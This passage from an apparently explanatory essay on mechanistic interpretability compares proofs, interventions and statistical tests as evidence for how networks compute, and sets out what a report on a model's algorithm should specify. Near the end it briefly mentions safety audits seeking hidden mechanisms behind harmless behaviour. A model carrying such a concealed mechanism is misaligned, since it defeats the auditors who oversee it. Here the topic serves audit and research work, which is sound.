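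There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of permutations. Testing them all took 2.20 seconds on average. The proof was faster, at 0.75 seconds, because the symmetry of the idealised network lets one input stand for all the others. The proof's advantage grows with the size of the task. For networks of the same width, going from 120 permutations to the 720 permutations of six objects would multiply the work of testing every pair by about 216 and the work of the proof by about 36.

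Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, and the guarantees were mostly close to either 100% or zero. When they inspected the networks, they found that 45 departed from the explanation, for example because some of the pairs of vectors it requires were missing. The average guarantee was practically zero for these 45 and 91.7% for the other 55. The proof therefore revealed a gap in the explanation that could not be detected from the networks' answers, which were all correct.

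Interventions had been less informative here. Stander and colleagues had tested their coset account with a series of interventions, and the results were consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results were still consistent with it. They conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it, while proofs can provide strong evidence for an explanation but weaker evidence against it. A proof may fail only because its estimates are too cautious. Even a successful proof doesn't show that the explanation is unique, since a different one might support an equally good guarantee.

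### The Pizza as an integral

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, applied the method to the Pizza algorithm for modular addition. The earlier account held that the MLP doubles an angle, but Zhong and colleagues had checked this by running the MLP on every input. Yip and colleagues explained how the weights do it. For one circle, and leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, the neurons together approximate

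∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where the integral runs over a full turn, from −π to π. One can estimate an integral by adding up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve, and each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its position φ comes from the neuron's input weights. The 2φ in the formula requires the angle in its output weights to be twice as large, and the trained weights followed this rule almost exactly.

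The four-ReLU approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t is the same sum with four rectangles, at φ = 0, π/2, π and 3π/2. Trained networks use many more rectangles, so their approximation is finer. Because the error depends on the gaps between the rectangles and the steepness of the curve, Yip and colleagues could calculate an upper bound on it from the weights alone, without running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

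### How far proofs reach

These networks have a single hidden layer or transformer block and perform a task that mathematicians understand completely. A proof would be especially valuable for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, too many to test. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle is that researchers have had to write such proofs by hand. The paper explores crosscoders, which describe activations in several layers with one shared set of features, as a possible starting point, but it leaves a complete proof for later work. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead adds provable guarantees to the automated search for circuits.

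Statistical guarantees already extend further, to language models with billions of parameters. He and colleagues tested claims such as "at most three attention heads suffice" in seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if swapping its activations between two prompts changed the answer as expected in more than a chosen share of cases. They registered each claim in advance, along with the number of interventions they expected to need, then kept intervening on new random prompts until the evidence met a fixed standard. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each.

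The wording of a claim affects how much testing it needs. Showing that some pair of heads is enough takes only one successful pair, but showing that no pair is enough means excluding all of them, which took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model. Estimating a circuit's success rate from 100 prompts was unreliable. When the best circuit fell half a percentage point short of the required rate, this method still accepted it 38% of the time.

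These guarantees hold for prompts drawn in the same way as those in the test, whereas a proof covers every input in its scope. They also cover only which heads are enough, not what those heads compute. On questions about countries' capitals, one model needed exactly two heads and two others from the same family needed exactly three, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate. The different number of heads doesn't by itself show that the models use different algorithms.

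### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some philosophers and researchers hold what Méloux and colleagues describe as a pragmatic position, that an explanation need only predict what a model will do and help people control it. This position came up in a dispute over fitted alignment maps. Critics argued that swaps along fitted directions can work through dormant pathways, which the model doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent its mechanism. Defenders answered in part that they could still use the resulting explanations to predict and manipulate the model.

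Pragmatists can also cite classical mechanics. Its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so no experiment could distinguish between them. An engineer can use whichever is more convenient.

The opposing argument is that competing explanations of a network are seldom equivalent in this way, because they agree on the tests researchers have run but may disagree on others. For example, an engineer might want a model to give a different capital for Texas. If the model answers a question about a city by first looking up its state, changing one stored fact should change the answer for Dallas, Houston and every other Texan city. If it recalls the capital directly from the city, the engineer has to change a separate fact for each city. Both explanations could have predicted all of the model's answers before the change, but the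 engineer needs the correct one to know which facts to edit.

The example is about control, the pragmatists' own standard, so it shows that they too need to exclude rivals that would lead them to act differently. This is harder in safety audits because, as He and colleagues note, auditors must find out whether a hidden mechanism lies behind harmless behaviour. They don't know which inputs would activate it, so the untested cases may be the most important ones. It is reasonable to demand that no remaining rival predict something different about the intended use, but not that only one explanation remain at every level of detail.

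### What to put in a report

A claim about a model's algorithm should specify the model, the inputs, the level of description and the rivals that the evidence excludes. "Language models look up the country first" specifies none of these properly. Shalev Merin's experiment supports a narrower claim:

- Model: Qwen2.5-7B.
- Inputs: questions about the capital of a city's country, for 1,038 cities that the model knows, after three worked examples.
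- Level of description: a variable that distinguishes countries, carried at the city's name. The claim doesn't say which heads or neurons compute it.
- Rivals excluded: that the answer depends only on a copy of the city's name, and that the model relies on the country information at the last position in the layers tested.
- Rival remaining: that the variable is the capital itself, recalled directly from the city.

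Researchers should also report the results of their controls, the margin by which the model originally favored the right answer, and the number of neurons that were enough to change it, as Yavuz recommends.
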